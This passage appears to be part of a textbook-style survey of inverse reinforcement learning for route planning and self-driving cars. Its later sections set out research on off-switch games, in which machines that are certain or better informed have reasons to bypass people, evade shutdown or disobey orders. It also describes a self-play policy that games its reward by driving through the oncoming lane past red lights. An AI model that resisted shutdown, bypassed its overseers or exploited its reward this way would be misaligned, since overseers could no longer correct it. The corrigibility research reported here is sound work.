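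Skalse and Abate also proved that slightly misjudging the expert's policy can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Two drivers with opposite preferences behave almost identically if both preferences are very weak, so a tiny error in measuring a driver's behaviour can lead us to infer the opposite preference.

These are worst cases. Hong and colleagues found a similar one, in which the recorded behaviour differs from the assumed rule only at the exact actions in the data, such as particular steering angles. They consider this unlikely in practice, and they proved a more encouraging result under extra conditions. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward weights, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Then

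$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how differently the two policies assign probabilities to actions, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving this difference halves the bound on the squared error, so better models of people give better guarantees.

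The constant $c$ comes from the main condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a weight starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The exponential formula has this property in the three-plan example. As $w_r$ rises from zero, the driver shifts from Plan A to B and then to C, so the probability of Plan B rises, then falls, and never rises again. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single set of weights.

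Skalse and Abate object that this last assumption fails in most real cases and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. They also point out that two reward functions can have similar weights and still rank policies in opposite orders.

Much of the disagreement is about how freely the reward can vary. A weighted sum of minutes, crashes and fuel cannot include a hidden toll. In that setting, a belief that was wrong by a factor of four made the weight on crashes wrong by the same factor, which is bad but proportionate. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is among those allowed. A neural network that can assign any cost to any situation lacks this protection.

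In experiments by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the assumed rule did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, which supports the more hopeful view. They simulated several biases in grid tasks and a spacecraft-landing game, and also used demonstrations from real people.

### Treating a biased driver as a careless one

Larger errors can make the estimate less accurate than it was before any observations. Suppose that $w_r$ is initially equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 5. The true value is 1, but the driver thinks crashes are a quarter as likely as they are. By the exponential formula, this driver takes Plans A and B on about 45 per cent of trips each and Plan C on 9 per cent. Ten trips might include five by Plan A, four by Plan B and one by Plan C.

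An observer who assumes the expert's beliefs are correct will then give $w_r = 0.1$ a probability of 97 per cent. The probability of the true value will have fallen to 3 per cent, from 33 per cent before the first trip. An observer who knew about the false belief would consider 0.1 and 1 about equally likely.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulated people. They used simulations because a real person's true reward must itself be inferred, so an experimenter can't use it to check the result. The simulated biases included short-sightedness, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and a stronger reaction to losses than to gains. Treating a biased person's errors as random noise could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the original probabilities for each possible reward. An observer who knew the type of bias but misjudged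 its strength still did better than one who assumed random noise.

A biased person can even reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational one. The researchers generated 20 random tasks, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions, and gave the observer a correct model of how the person makes decisions. Every bias except the one about gains and losses had some strength at which the observer learned more from 30 actions by the biased person than from 30 by the rational one.

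In their driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not they care much about speed, so an observer can't infer that preference from the manoeuvre. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they care about speed and stays in lane if they don't. The benefit depends on modelling the bias correctly, which is much easier in a simulation than on a road.

### Learning from worse drivers

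Drivers known to be less skilled can also be informative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that has recordings of professionals, test drivers and young trainees. The method needs one optimal expert and a known upper limit on how far each of the others falls short.

For example, if an expert takes Plan B, $w_r$ must be between 0.25 and 3.4. Suppose a second driver with the same costs takes Plan A, and we know that this driver's trips cost at most 1.50 euros more than the best plan. Plan A costs $2w_r - 0.50$ euros more than Plan B, so $w_r$ can be at most 1. If a third driver takes Plan C and it costs at most 1.40 euros more than the best plan, $w_r$ must be at least 0.6. These two imperfect drivers narrow the range from 0.25–3.4 to 0.6–1.

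Such a driver helps only if they behave differently from the expert and do nearly as well. A trainee who copies the professional adds no information, and a limit of 10 euros on the loss would not have narrowed the range. Someone also has to set the limits. A racing team can compare lap times, but it is hard to know how many euros' worth of time, fuel and risk an ordinary driver wastes without already knowing the price of a crash.

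### Risks to other people

A driver who makes no mistakes can still be a poor model for a car to copy. In the earlier example of whose interests count, a well-informed driver with a weight of 0.10 on crashes prefers Plan A, but adding the 0.20 that other road users would pay makes Plan B cheapest. By choosing A, the driver saves 0.30 euros and imposes an extra 0.40 euros of risk on other people.

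IRL could recover the driver's weight of 0.10 exactly. A better model of human error would not change that weight, because the driver has made no error. Recording more drivers doesn't solve the problem either if most of them make the same trade-off. Many people roll through stop signs, so a cost function that fits their driving will tend to penalise this only lightly.

The missing 0.20 has to be estimated from evidence about the other road users, such as what they pay to reduce their own risks. But a designer can't always add all of it to the driver's weight. If 0.02 of the driver's 0.10 already reflects concern for other people, adding the full 0.20 counts that concern twice, and the correct total is 0.28, not 0.30.

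One way to avoid this is to treat the risk to people in the car and the risk to people outside it as separate features. If the recordings include enough situations where the two risks differ, such as passing a cyclist closely to stay clear of an oncoming lorry, the designer can infer a weight for each from the driver's choices. They can then keep the driver's weight for people in the car and replace the weight for people outside it.

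## Do recovered costs work better than hand-tuned costs or direct imitation?

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues at Google tested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on the Google Maps route planner. They believe it is the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. The road network had 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and the training data contained 110 million recorded routes. The researchers looked for costs under which the lowest-cost route to a destination would be the one the traveller took.

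Route planning allows a fairly clean comparison, because the same search program can find the lowest-cost route under any cost function. The researchers compared the recovered cost with predicted travel time alone, and with predicted travel time plus penalties that engineers had tuned by hand for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

Worldwide, the recovered cost exactly matched the driver's route on 49.6 per cent of trips, compared with 42.8 per cent for the hand-tuned cost, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. Travel time alone matched 38.9 per cent, so the gain from learning from drivers was larger than the gain from hand-tuning. An exact match is a strict test because a single different stretch of road counts as a failure, and the average car trip covers about 100 stretches over nearly 10 km. The recovered cost made a smaller difference to the average overlap between the planned route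 and the real one, raising it from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent.

The figures for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers cover nine test cities because the researchers had no worldwide data for them. Exact matches there rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, a reported relative gain of 24.1 per cent. The hand-tuned penalties were a weak baseline, since they matched slightly fewer two-wheeler routes than travel time alone.

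### Where the gain came from

The researchers tried several kinds of learned cost in the same nine cities. The table gives the share of routes that each one matched exactly.

| Cost function | Learned parameters in the worldwide version | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | None | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | None | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
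| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate adjustment for every connection between roads | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus separate adjustments | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, learning better weights for general features such as distance, speed limit and road surface produced just over a third of the total gain. Giving every connection in the road network its own adjustment produced 86 per cent of the gain, without a neural network. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about particular places, which no engineer could have done by hand for 360 million connections.

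The choice of learning algorithm usually mattered less. With the most flexible cost, the maximum-entropy method matched 50.1 per cent of car routes, a Bayesian method 49.9 per cent, and the researchers' own method 50.3 per cent. Their method considers every possible route over the next few stretches of road and only the lowest-cost one after that. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way.

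All the learned costs in the study started from the hand-tuned cost and adjusted it, so we can't tell how well learning would have done on its own. The researchers also received the hand-tuned cost in finished form and couldn't see all the features behind it. Some of the gain may have come from features the engineers hadn't used, and some from better weights on the ones they had.

### A gate in Nottingham

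In Nottingham, the map data wrongly listed a road as private property because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The resulting penalty sent people on a long detour down a narrow road. The learned cost offset this penalty by giving the gated stretch a large reward. In Spokane, Washington, the map data had the opposite error. It listed a stretch with flexible posts across it as drivable, and the learned cost added a large penalty there.

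This is useful, but it changes what the recovered numbers mean. In Nottingham, the reward for driving through a gate corrects a mistake in the map and doesn't reflect a preference for gates. As with the toll and refund, the penalty and the reward cancel only while both are present. If someone corrected the map but kept the learned reward, the road's estimated cost would be too low.

Adjustments for particular roads also can't transfer to other roads. The researchers trained a separate model for each region, and each did worse in other regions. The test trips came from the same two weeks as the training trips, but from different days. This is a reasonable test for a map service, but it doesn't show how well the cost would work for a new bypass.

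A planner can also match travellers' routes without serving them well. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their cost will include some rewards that don't reflect what people want, because the recordings still contain poor routes after cleaning. A planner that learned from the driver who underestimates crashes would recommend Plan A, and that would count as a success in this test. The recorded trips also came from people who had navigation switched on. Some were presumably following a route Google Maps had suggested, so a match may partly measure agreement with the planner's earlier advice.

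### From a car park to the Las Vegas Strip

A car also has to decide several times a second how hard to brake or accelerate, in traffic that reacts to it. The first experiments on real vehicles avoided most of this difficulty. In 2008, Abbeel and colleagues used IRL to teach a robotic car to navigate a car park. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues write in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the method learned several driving styles from a handful of demonstrations, but the surroundings were static and the cost was a weighted sum of carefully hand-built features.

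Off-road robots used learned cost maps, which give each patch of ground a cost. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists path-planning work of this kind by Ratliff, Silver and Zucker. In Ratliff's approach, the program repeatedly adjusts the costs until the expert's path has the lowest cost by a set margin. Each round needs only an ordinary path search, so the method is fast. But it works poorly with noisy data. In Google's nine cities, its best version matched 48.5 per cent of car routes, while the best method overall matched 50.3 per cent.

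Phan-Minh and colleagues work at Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars. They describe their system, DriveIRL, as the first learned planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using IRL. It has three stages, and the researchers designed the first two by hand:

1. A generator proposes between 50 and 150 trajectories along the route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. A safety filter removes the dangerous ones. It checks whether the car could follow a trajectory for one second, then brake firmly, and still stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle braked hard.
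3. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the best one.

The researchers trained the network by the maximum-entropy method on about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn how to follow other traffic.

In simulation, DriveIRL had a collision rate of 0.1 per cent with its filter and 0.3 per cent without it, compared with 0.5 per cent for a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. DriveIRL's trajectories were also about half as far from the human driver's as the formula's were, but the formula gave a more comfortable ride.

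These results depended heavily on engineering choices. When the researchers removed the feature that estimates the time to a collision, the collision rate without the filter rose from 0.1 to 5.5 per cent on a smaller set of scenes. In training, the network learned to prefer the proposed trajectory closest to the human's in each scene. When the researchers allowed that trajectory to be one that might hit somebody, the collision rate rose to 3.6 per cent.

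Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route on the Las Vegas Strip, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the rules of the test required it. The drives were too short to provide much evidence about safety.

### A written cost and a learned one on the same streets

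Three years later, Motional ran a longer, more direct comparison. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee et al., 2025) tested four planners in the same type of car on public roads in Las Vegas. The first searches ahead for a good trajectory under a hand-written cost, with weights for collisions, clearance, speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). The second and third are DriveIRL without and with its safety filter. The fourth, TreeIRL, uses the hand-written cost to find up to 100 promising trajectories, then uses a learned cost to choose the most human-like one.

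| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written cost | 115.8 | 7.7 | 1.40 |
| Learned cost (DriveIRL) | 64.3 | 1.4 | 1.74 |
| Learned cost with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.8 | 1.05 |
| Hand-written, then learned cost (TreeIRL) | 268.4 | 17.9 | 2.42 |

The planner needed safety takeovers about five times as often with the learned cost alone as with the hand-written one. Adding the filter made the rates about equal, corresponding to 13 takeovers for the filtered planner and 15 for the hand-written cost. The combination did better than either, with less than half the takeover rate of the hand-written cost.

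Some of DriveIRL's takeovers are better blamed on its trajectory generator than on its learned cost. Tomov and colleagues point out that most of the trajectories it proposes accelerate or brake too much for the situation, and that sometimes none of them is suitable. A cost can only be used to choose among the options available. Google's researchers also decided against using a learned cost to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests, because the traveller's real route often wasn't among them.

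All four planners controlled only the car's speed along its lane. The takeovers also depended on the safety driver's judgement, and in simulated replays a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. The four planners had much more similar results in 717 detailed simulations, with front collisions in 3 to 5 per cent of runs. Still, TreeIRL's results suggest that it is sensible to use a written cost to rule out bad manoeuvres and a learned one to choose how to carry out a good one. A rule against hitting the car in front is much easier to write than a description of how a considerate driver slows down behind it.

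### How small mistakes compound

Behavioural cloning needs neither a cost function nor a planner, but its mistakes can build up over a drive. A cloned policy learns what to do in the situations the expert reached. If it steers slightly wrong, the car ends up somewhere the expert rarely went. The policy is less reliable there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further away.

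Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in familiar situations, and never recovers from its first one. On a drive of $T$ steps, a mistake at the first step spoils all $T$ of them, a mistake at the second spoils $T-1$, and so on. The average number of spoiled steps is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2.$$

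At ten steps a second, a ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000, the limit is an average of 180 spoiled steps, or 18 seconds off course. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the limit to 72 seconds. A policy that recovered at once from every mistake would spoil an average of 0.06 steps in ten minutes and 0.12 in twenty.

A planner with a recovered cost can correct its errors more easily than a direct imitator. If the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, the planner plans again from the new position and steers back because being off centre has a cost, even if no demonstration began there. But this works only if the cost is right in unfamiliar situations. Tomov and colleagues write that DriveIRL inherits some of imitation's safety problems. Phan-Minh and colleagues had to train it from slightly wrong starting positions and speeds. Without this, its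 tailgating rate rose from 1.5 to 5.5 per cent.

Motional's simulations allow a rough comparison of direct imitation with recovered costs. Over 7,051 scenes from Las Vegas, a planner trained by imitation caused collisions in 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for both DriveIRL without its filter and the hand-written cost. Imitation did about as well as DriveIRL on the other measures. It made slightly more progress along the route, scored 0.97 for comfort compared with DriveIRL's 0.99, and stayed almost as close to the human driver's path. The imitation planner was originally a model for forecasting how vehicles will move, so an imitation planner designed for driving might have done better.

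### When copying does as well

To keep a cloned policy from drifting, engineers can add artificial mistakes and their corrections to the training data, or let the policy drive in a simulator and ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. They can also collect far more data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) credits the growth of large driving datasets with "tremendous progress" in cloning for systems that drive directly from sensor data.

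With enough recordings, direct imitation has examples of most ordinary situations, so a learned cost adds less. But recordings of good drivers contain few close calls, which remains a problem for both imitation and IRL.

A cost has a clearer advantage over direct imitation when the destination changes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a cloned policy that learns to turn right at a particular intersection, which is useful only if the next driver is going the same way. In a town with 1,000 stretches of road and three possible turns at the end of each, a table of costs needs 3,000 numbers whatever the destination, while a table of drivers' turns needs 3,000 for each destination, or three million if every stretch can be a destination.

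Google chose recovered costs over a copied policy because it can compute the cost of each connection once, store the results, and answer each request with a fast ordinary search. A copied policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route, which the researchers considered impractical. They therefore left it out of their comparison, so their results don't show whether it would have matched travellers' routes better or worse.

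### Learning to drive without watching anyone

Reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward avoids compounding errors because the policy is trained in the situations its own mistakes lead to. But it needs a simulator with realistic traffic, and simulating other drivers well is about as hard as driving well. *Self-play* avoids this problem by using the same policy to control every car, so the traffic improves as the policy does.

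In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, can simulate 42 years of driving an hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. The policy was trained without any human driving data, yet it achieved the best results to date on three independent benchmarks, including one with recorded human traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that simulated cars reached 99.8 per cent of their goals, with collisions or off-road incidents in under 0.8 per cent of 10,000 new scenes.

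These results are the best evidence that a simple written reward can be enough. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) follows Gigaflow's design and lists the full reward it used. A car gains 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing red lights and accelerating or braking too sharply. It also earns small amounts for staying near the centre of its lane, pointing the right way and moving.

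The collision penalty is lax by the indifference test. A car that crashes at 10 metres a second loses at most 2 points, which it can regain by reaching eight waypoints, and that takes about 40 seconds. But if the penalty setting is severe enough, a crash also ends the run, so the car loses all the points it could still have earned. A low penalty probably does less harm once a policy can reach nearly every waypoint safely, because such a policy gains little by taking risks.

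In self-play, each simulated car draws most of its weights at random, including its penalty for collisions, and the policy receives these weights as inputs. One policy therefore learns to drive for a range of preferences. In the three-plan example, this would mean that nobody has to choose $w_r$ before training, but someone still has to choose it before the car goes on the road.

Other teams have found Gigaflow's results hard to reproduce. Sisask and colleagues trained two much smaller models on a map of Tartu, in Estonia. On three benchmarks in a driving simulator, the models scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 92 to 99. The version Motional built for its comparison with TreeIRL left the drivable area in 11 per cent of scenes and scored 0.38 for comfort, while most other planners scored above 0.9.

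Some of the failures in Tartu's models came directly from the hand-written reward. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses points for crossing it. The policy learned to pull into the oncoming lane, which has no such line, and drive past the light. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others came from a difference between the rules used in training and in the test.

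The reward also had no penalty for driving through a stop sign, because the map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. The policy usually stopped only if another vehicle was coming. Of the 117 stop-sign violations that the researchers watched, 14 per cent created a dangerous situation.

A flawed reward can't explain the whole gap. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow used very similar rules for traffic lights, yet its cars ran very few red lights. Sisask and colleagues' models had about a tenth as many parameters and had never trained on the simulator's maps.

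### Mixing the methods

A policy that scores well under a hand-written reward may still not drive as people expect. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since an unpredictable car can't coordinate safely with human drivers. It therefore adds a reward for acting like a large model of human driving. This resembles the penalty Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for straying from ordinary behaviour, and is a simple way to get some of the benefits of IRL without recovering anyone's preferences.

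A small amount of human driving data may be enough to improve a policy trained by self-play. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of demonstrations to self-play on 100 maps raised the main score from 0.60 to 0.72 (higher is better). Three hours of demonstrations raised it only to 0.66. Training on 10,000 maps with no human data helped more than either, with a score of 0.89.

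Developers of self-driving vehicles now use several of these methods. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that imitation, reinforcement learning and learned models of the world are common in simulation and increasingly common in vehicles on the road. Cloning is the most widely used form of imitation. According to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the company trains its self-driving trucks by self-play because the most dangerous situations are so rare that someone could drive for years without meeting a particular one. Motional's test cars used IRL, but the safest of its planners also relied on a hand-written cost.

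Few developers seem to trust a learned planner on its own. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) covers 641 papers and finds that learned methods mostly handle higher-level decisions, such as which manoeuvre to make. Conventional methods, including explicit rules and optimal control, then work out the detailed movement and serve as a safety layer.

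## Does inferring objectives from people make advanced AI safer?

A driver or a safety layer can overrule a car's bad plan only if the car allows it, and a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist. In *Human Compatible*, Russell therefore proposes building machines that try to give people what they want but are uncertain what that is. Such a machine can learn about its objective from what people do, including switching it off.

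### What waiting is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a game between a robot and a person. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a car is evaluating Plan A, and if the passenger stops it, the passenger will drive Plan B instead. Plan A is $0.50 - 2w_r$ euros better than Plan B. The car assigns a 90 per cent probability to $w_r$ being 0.1 and a 10 per cent probability to it being 1, and the passenger knows the true value.

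| Car's choice | Gain if $w_r = 0.1$ | Gain if $w_r = 1$ | Average gain over Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Plan A at once | 0.30 | −1.50 | 0.12 |
| Propose Plan A and wait | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Hand over to the passenger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 0.15 euros more than going ahead, even though the car assigns a 90 per cent probability to its plan being right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action turning out well and some to it turning out badly.

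A car that was certain that $w_r$ was 0.1 would gain nothing by waiting. If the passenger stopped it by mistake one time in ten, waiting would be worth 0.27 euros and going ahead 0.30, so the car would have a reason to disable the switch. The uncertain car does best by waiting as long as the passenger makes the wrong decision less than about 36 per cent of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the result to machines that estimate a person's preferences from signals, and proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

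A machine should not always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers can't make a machine safe just by making it very unsure. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

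The passenger's time also costs 0.25 euros a minute, so the 0.15 euros gained by waiting is worth a delay of at most 36 seconds. If the car becomes 99 per cent sure that $w_r$ is 0.1, waiting gains only 0.015 euros, which is worth less than four seconds. The car therefore has less reason to defer as it grows more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this calculation into assistants based on language models. The assistant lists what the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. On a household planning benchmark, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per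 cent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Another language model simulated the users. Reasoning models without this calculation generally asked fewer questions when allowed to reason more.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A machine can also be uncertain about an objective that someone has written down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in those situations. If $w^*$ is the true set of reward weights and $\tilde w$ the written one, then

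$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi},$$

where $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals that the robot produces when it optimises $\tilde w$ in the designer's test situations, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

The engineer's written cost included time and fuel but left out crashes. If every plan on the test trips had the same crash rate, crashes would add the same amount to every plan's cost whatever $w_r$ was. The written cost would then lead to good behaviour for any $w_r$, so the missing term would not be evidence that crashes don't matter. But if the engineer had tested the car on the trip with Plans A, B and C and approved when it took A, that would suggest a low $w_r$.

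Suppose the crash rates were the same in testing, and the car still assigns equal probability to $w_r$ being 0, 1 or 5. It then finds Plan D, the fast plan with 40 crashes per million trips. A car that minimises the cost as written chooses D. One that uses the average weight of 2 chooses B, which costs 12.50 euros compared with 87.45 for D. One that plans for the worst case, a weight of 5, chooses C.

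Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The designer prefers dirt paths to grass and has never thought about lava. The training map has no lava, but 5 per cent of the test map is covered in it. A robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava. The inverse method leaves the weight on lava uncertain, because any weight would have produced the same behaviour in training. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average weight is zero, so a robot that planned for the average would ignore it. The researchers therefore made the robot plan for the worst weights that were still plausible, and it ran into lava less often than the literal robot.

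The method still helped in a harder version, where the robot had no feature for lava and received 50 numbers describing each square. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The researchers simulated the designers too, so the experiment doesn't test whether real engineers make the mistakes the formula assumes. Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. The researchers expect asking the designer about unfamiliar things to work better. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each test environment and combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence about the intended one. This was easier for designers and gave better results.

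### Demonstrating for a learner

Most IRL methods assume that the expert simply does the task while the machine watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the person and the machine as players in a game who receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. The machine tries to maximise the person's reward rather than adopting it as its own, so a robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning learns to fetch coffee for them rather than get coffee for itself.

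Both players benefit from what the machine learns, so the person has a reason to teach it. In the paper's example, a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and each staple is worth $1-\theta$.

If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert working alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 in the demonstration, the person gains 4.1 afterwards. In general, one of each is the better demonstration if

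$$1 + 50 \ge 92\max(\theta,\, 1-\theta),$$

which holds for $\theta$ between about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ was exactly 0.5.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive demonstrator visited several good spots. The robot, which used maximum-entropy IRL, performed significantly better when it learned from the instructive demonstrations.

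A robot can misjudge whether a person is teaching it or just doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that takes a teacher's actions at face value does better than one that looks for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching. A designer who is unsure therefore has reason to assume that the person is just doing the task. Still, correctly recognising teaching can help a lot. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a class of assistance games in which a teaching action reveals the goal in a single step, while standard inverse optimal control can't distinguish goals that lead to the same efficient behaviour.

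### Building houses in Minecraft

Early versions of these games had about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to a game based on Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to work out what would help. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because it put most of its early blocks in the wrong place. The researchers' program instead learned to predict the goal and the person's next action, and used both predictions to plan ahead.

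With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by imitation built about 3 per cent. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the one trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. The new assistant also learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them.

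The program needs a model of how people act. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real players badly and finished houses much too fast. Combining planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people gave better results. Modelling how people respond to a machine that affects their health or their politics is much harder, and mistakes would be far more serious.

### When the machine is sure and wrong

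Russell's argument holds only if the machine considers the true objective possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it doesn't. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the machine thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it to do. In half of those cases the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the person can gain in all the other cases.

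Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying has no benefit. If engineers hard-wire it to obey, the average result rises to 0.9. But a machine that can avoid situations where people can give the command has a reason to do so. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on something like one small, verified component, since people need it most when the rest of the system is faulty.

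Inference from people can produce the same false confidence. After ten trips by the driver who underestimates crashes, the observer was almost certain of a weight that was far too low. A car using that estimate would have little reason to ask before taking Plan A. Even if it asked, a passenger who also underestimates crashes might well approve.

Inferring people's preferences more accurately can also give a robot a reason to disobey their orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if people's orders are imperfect, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can always do better than one that follows every order. The paper also studies what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong, and suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience.

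A more basic objection is that the true objective may not exist. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values can't be measured on a common scale. If that is right, even a machine that is uncertain about a person's utility function is wrong to assume that the person has one. For a choice among three routes, a rough exchange rate between values may be good enough. The objection is much stronger for a system that has to weigh freedom against safety for a whole society.

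### When the machine knows more than the person

The passenger in the off-switch example knew which plan was better, but real passengers can't see crash rates, even though the car might have that data. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks.

In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

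| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best rule is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average result of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the person, even though the person is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

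Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer to a person without loss if the person knows everything the machine knows. If the person knows less than that, giving them more information can make the machine defer less, and so can giving the machine less information. The model allows only one decision and assumes that asking the person takes no time or effort. Still, the result is a serious problem for Russell's proposal, because the machines people would most want to switch off are likely to know things people don't.

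### How language models get their objectives

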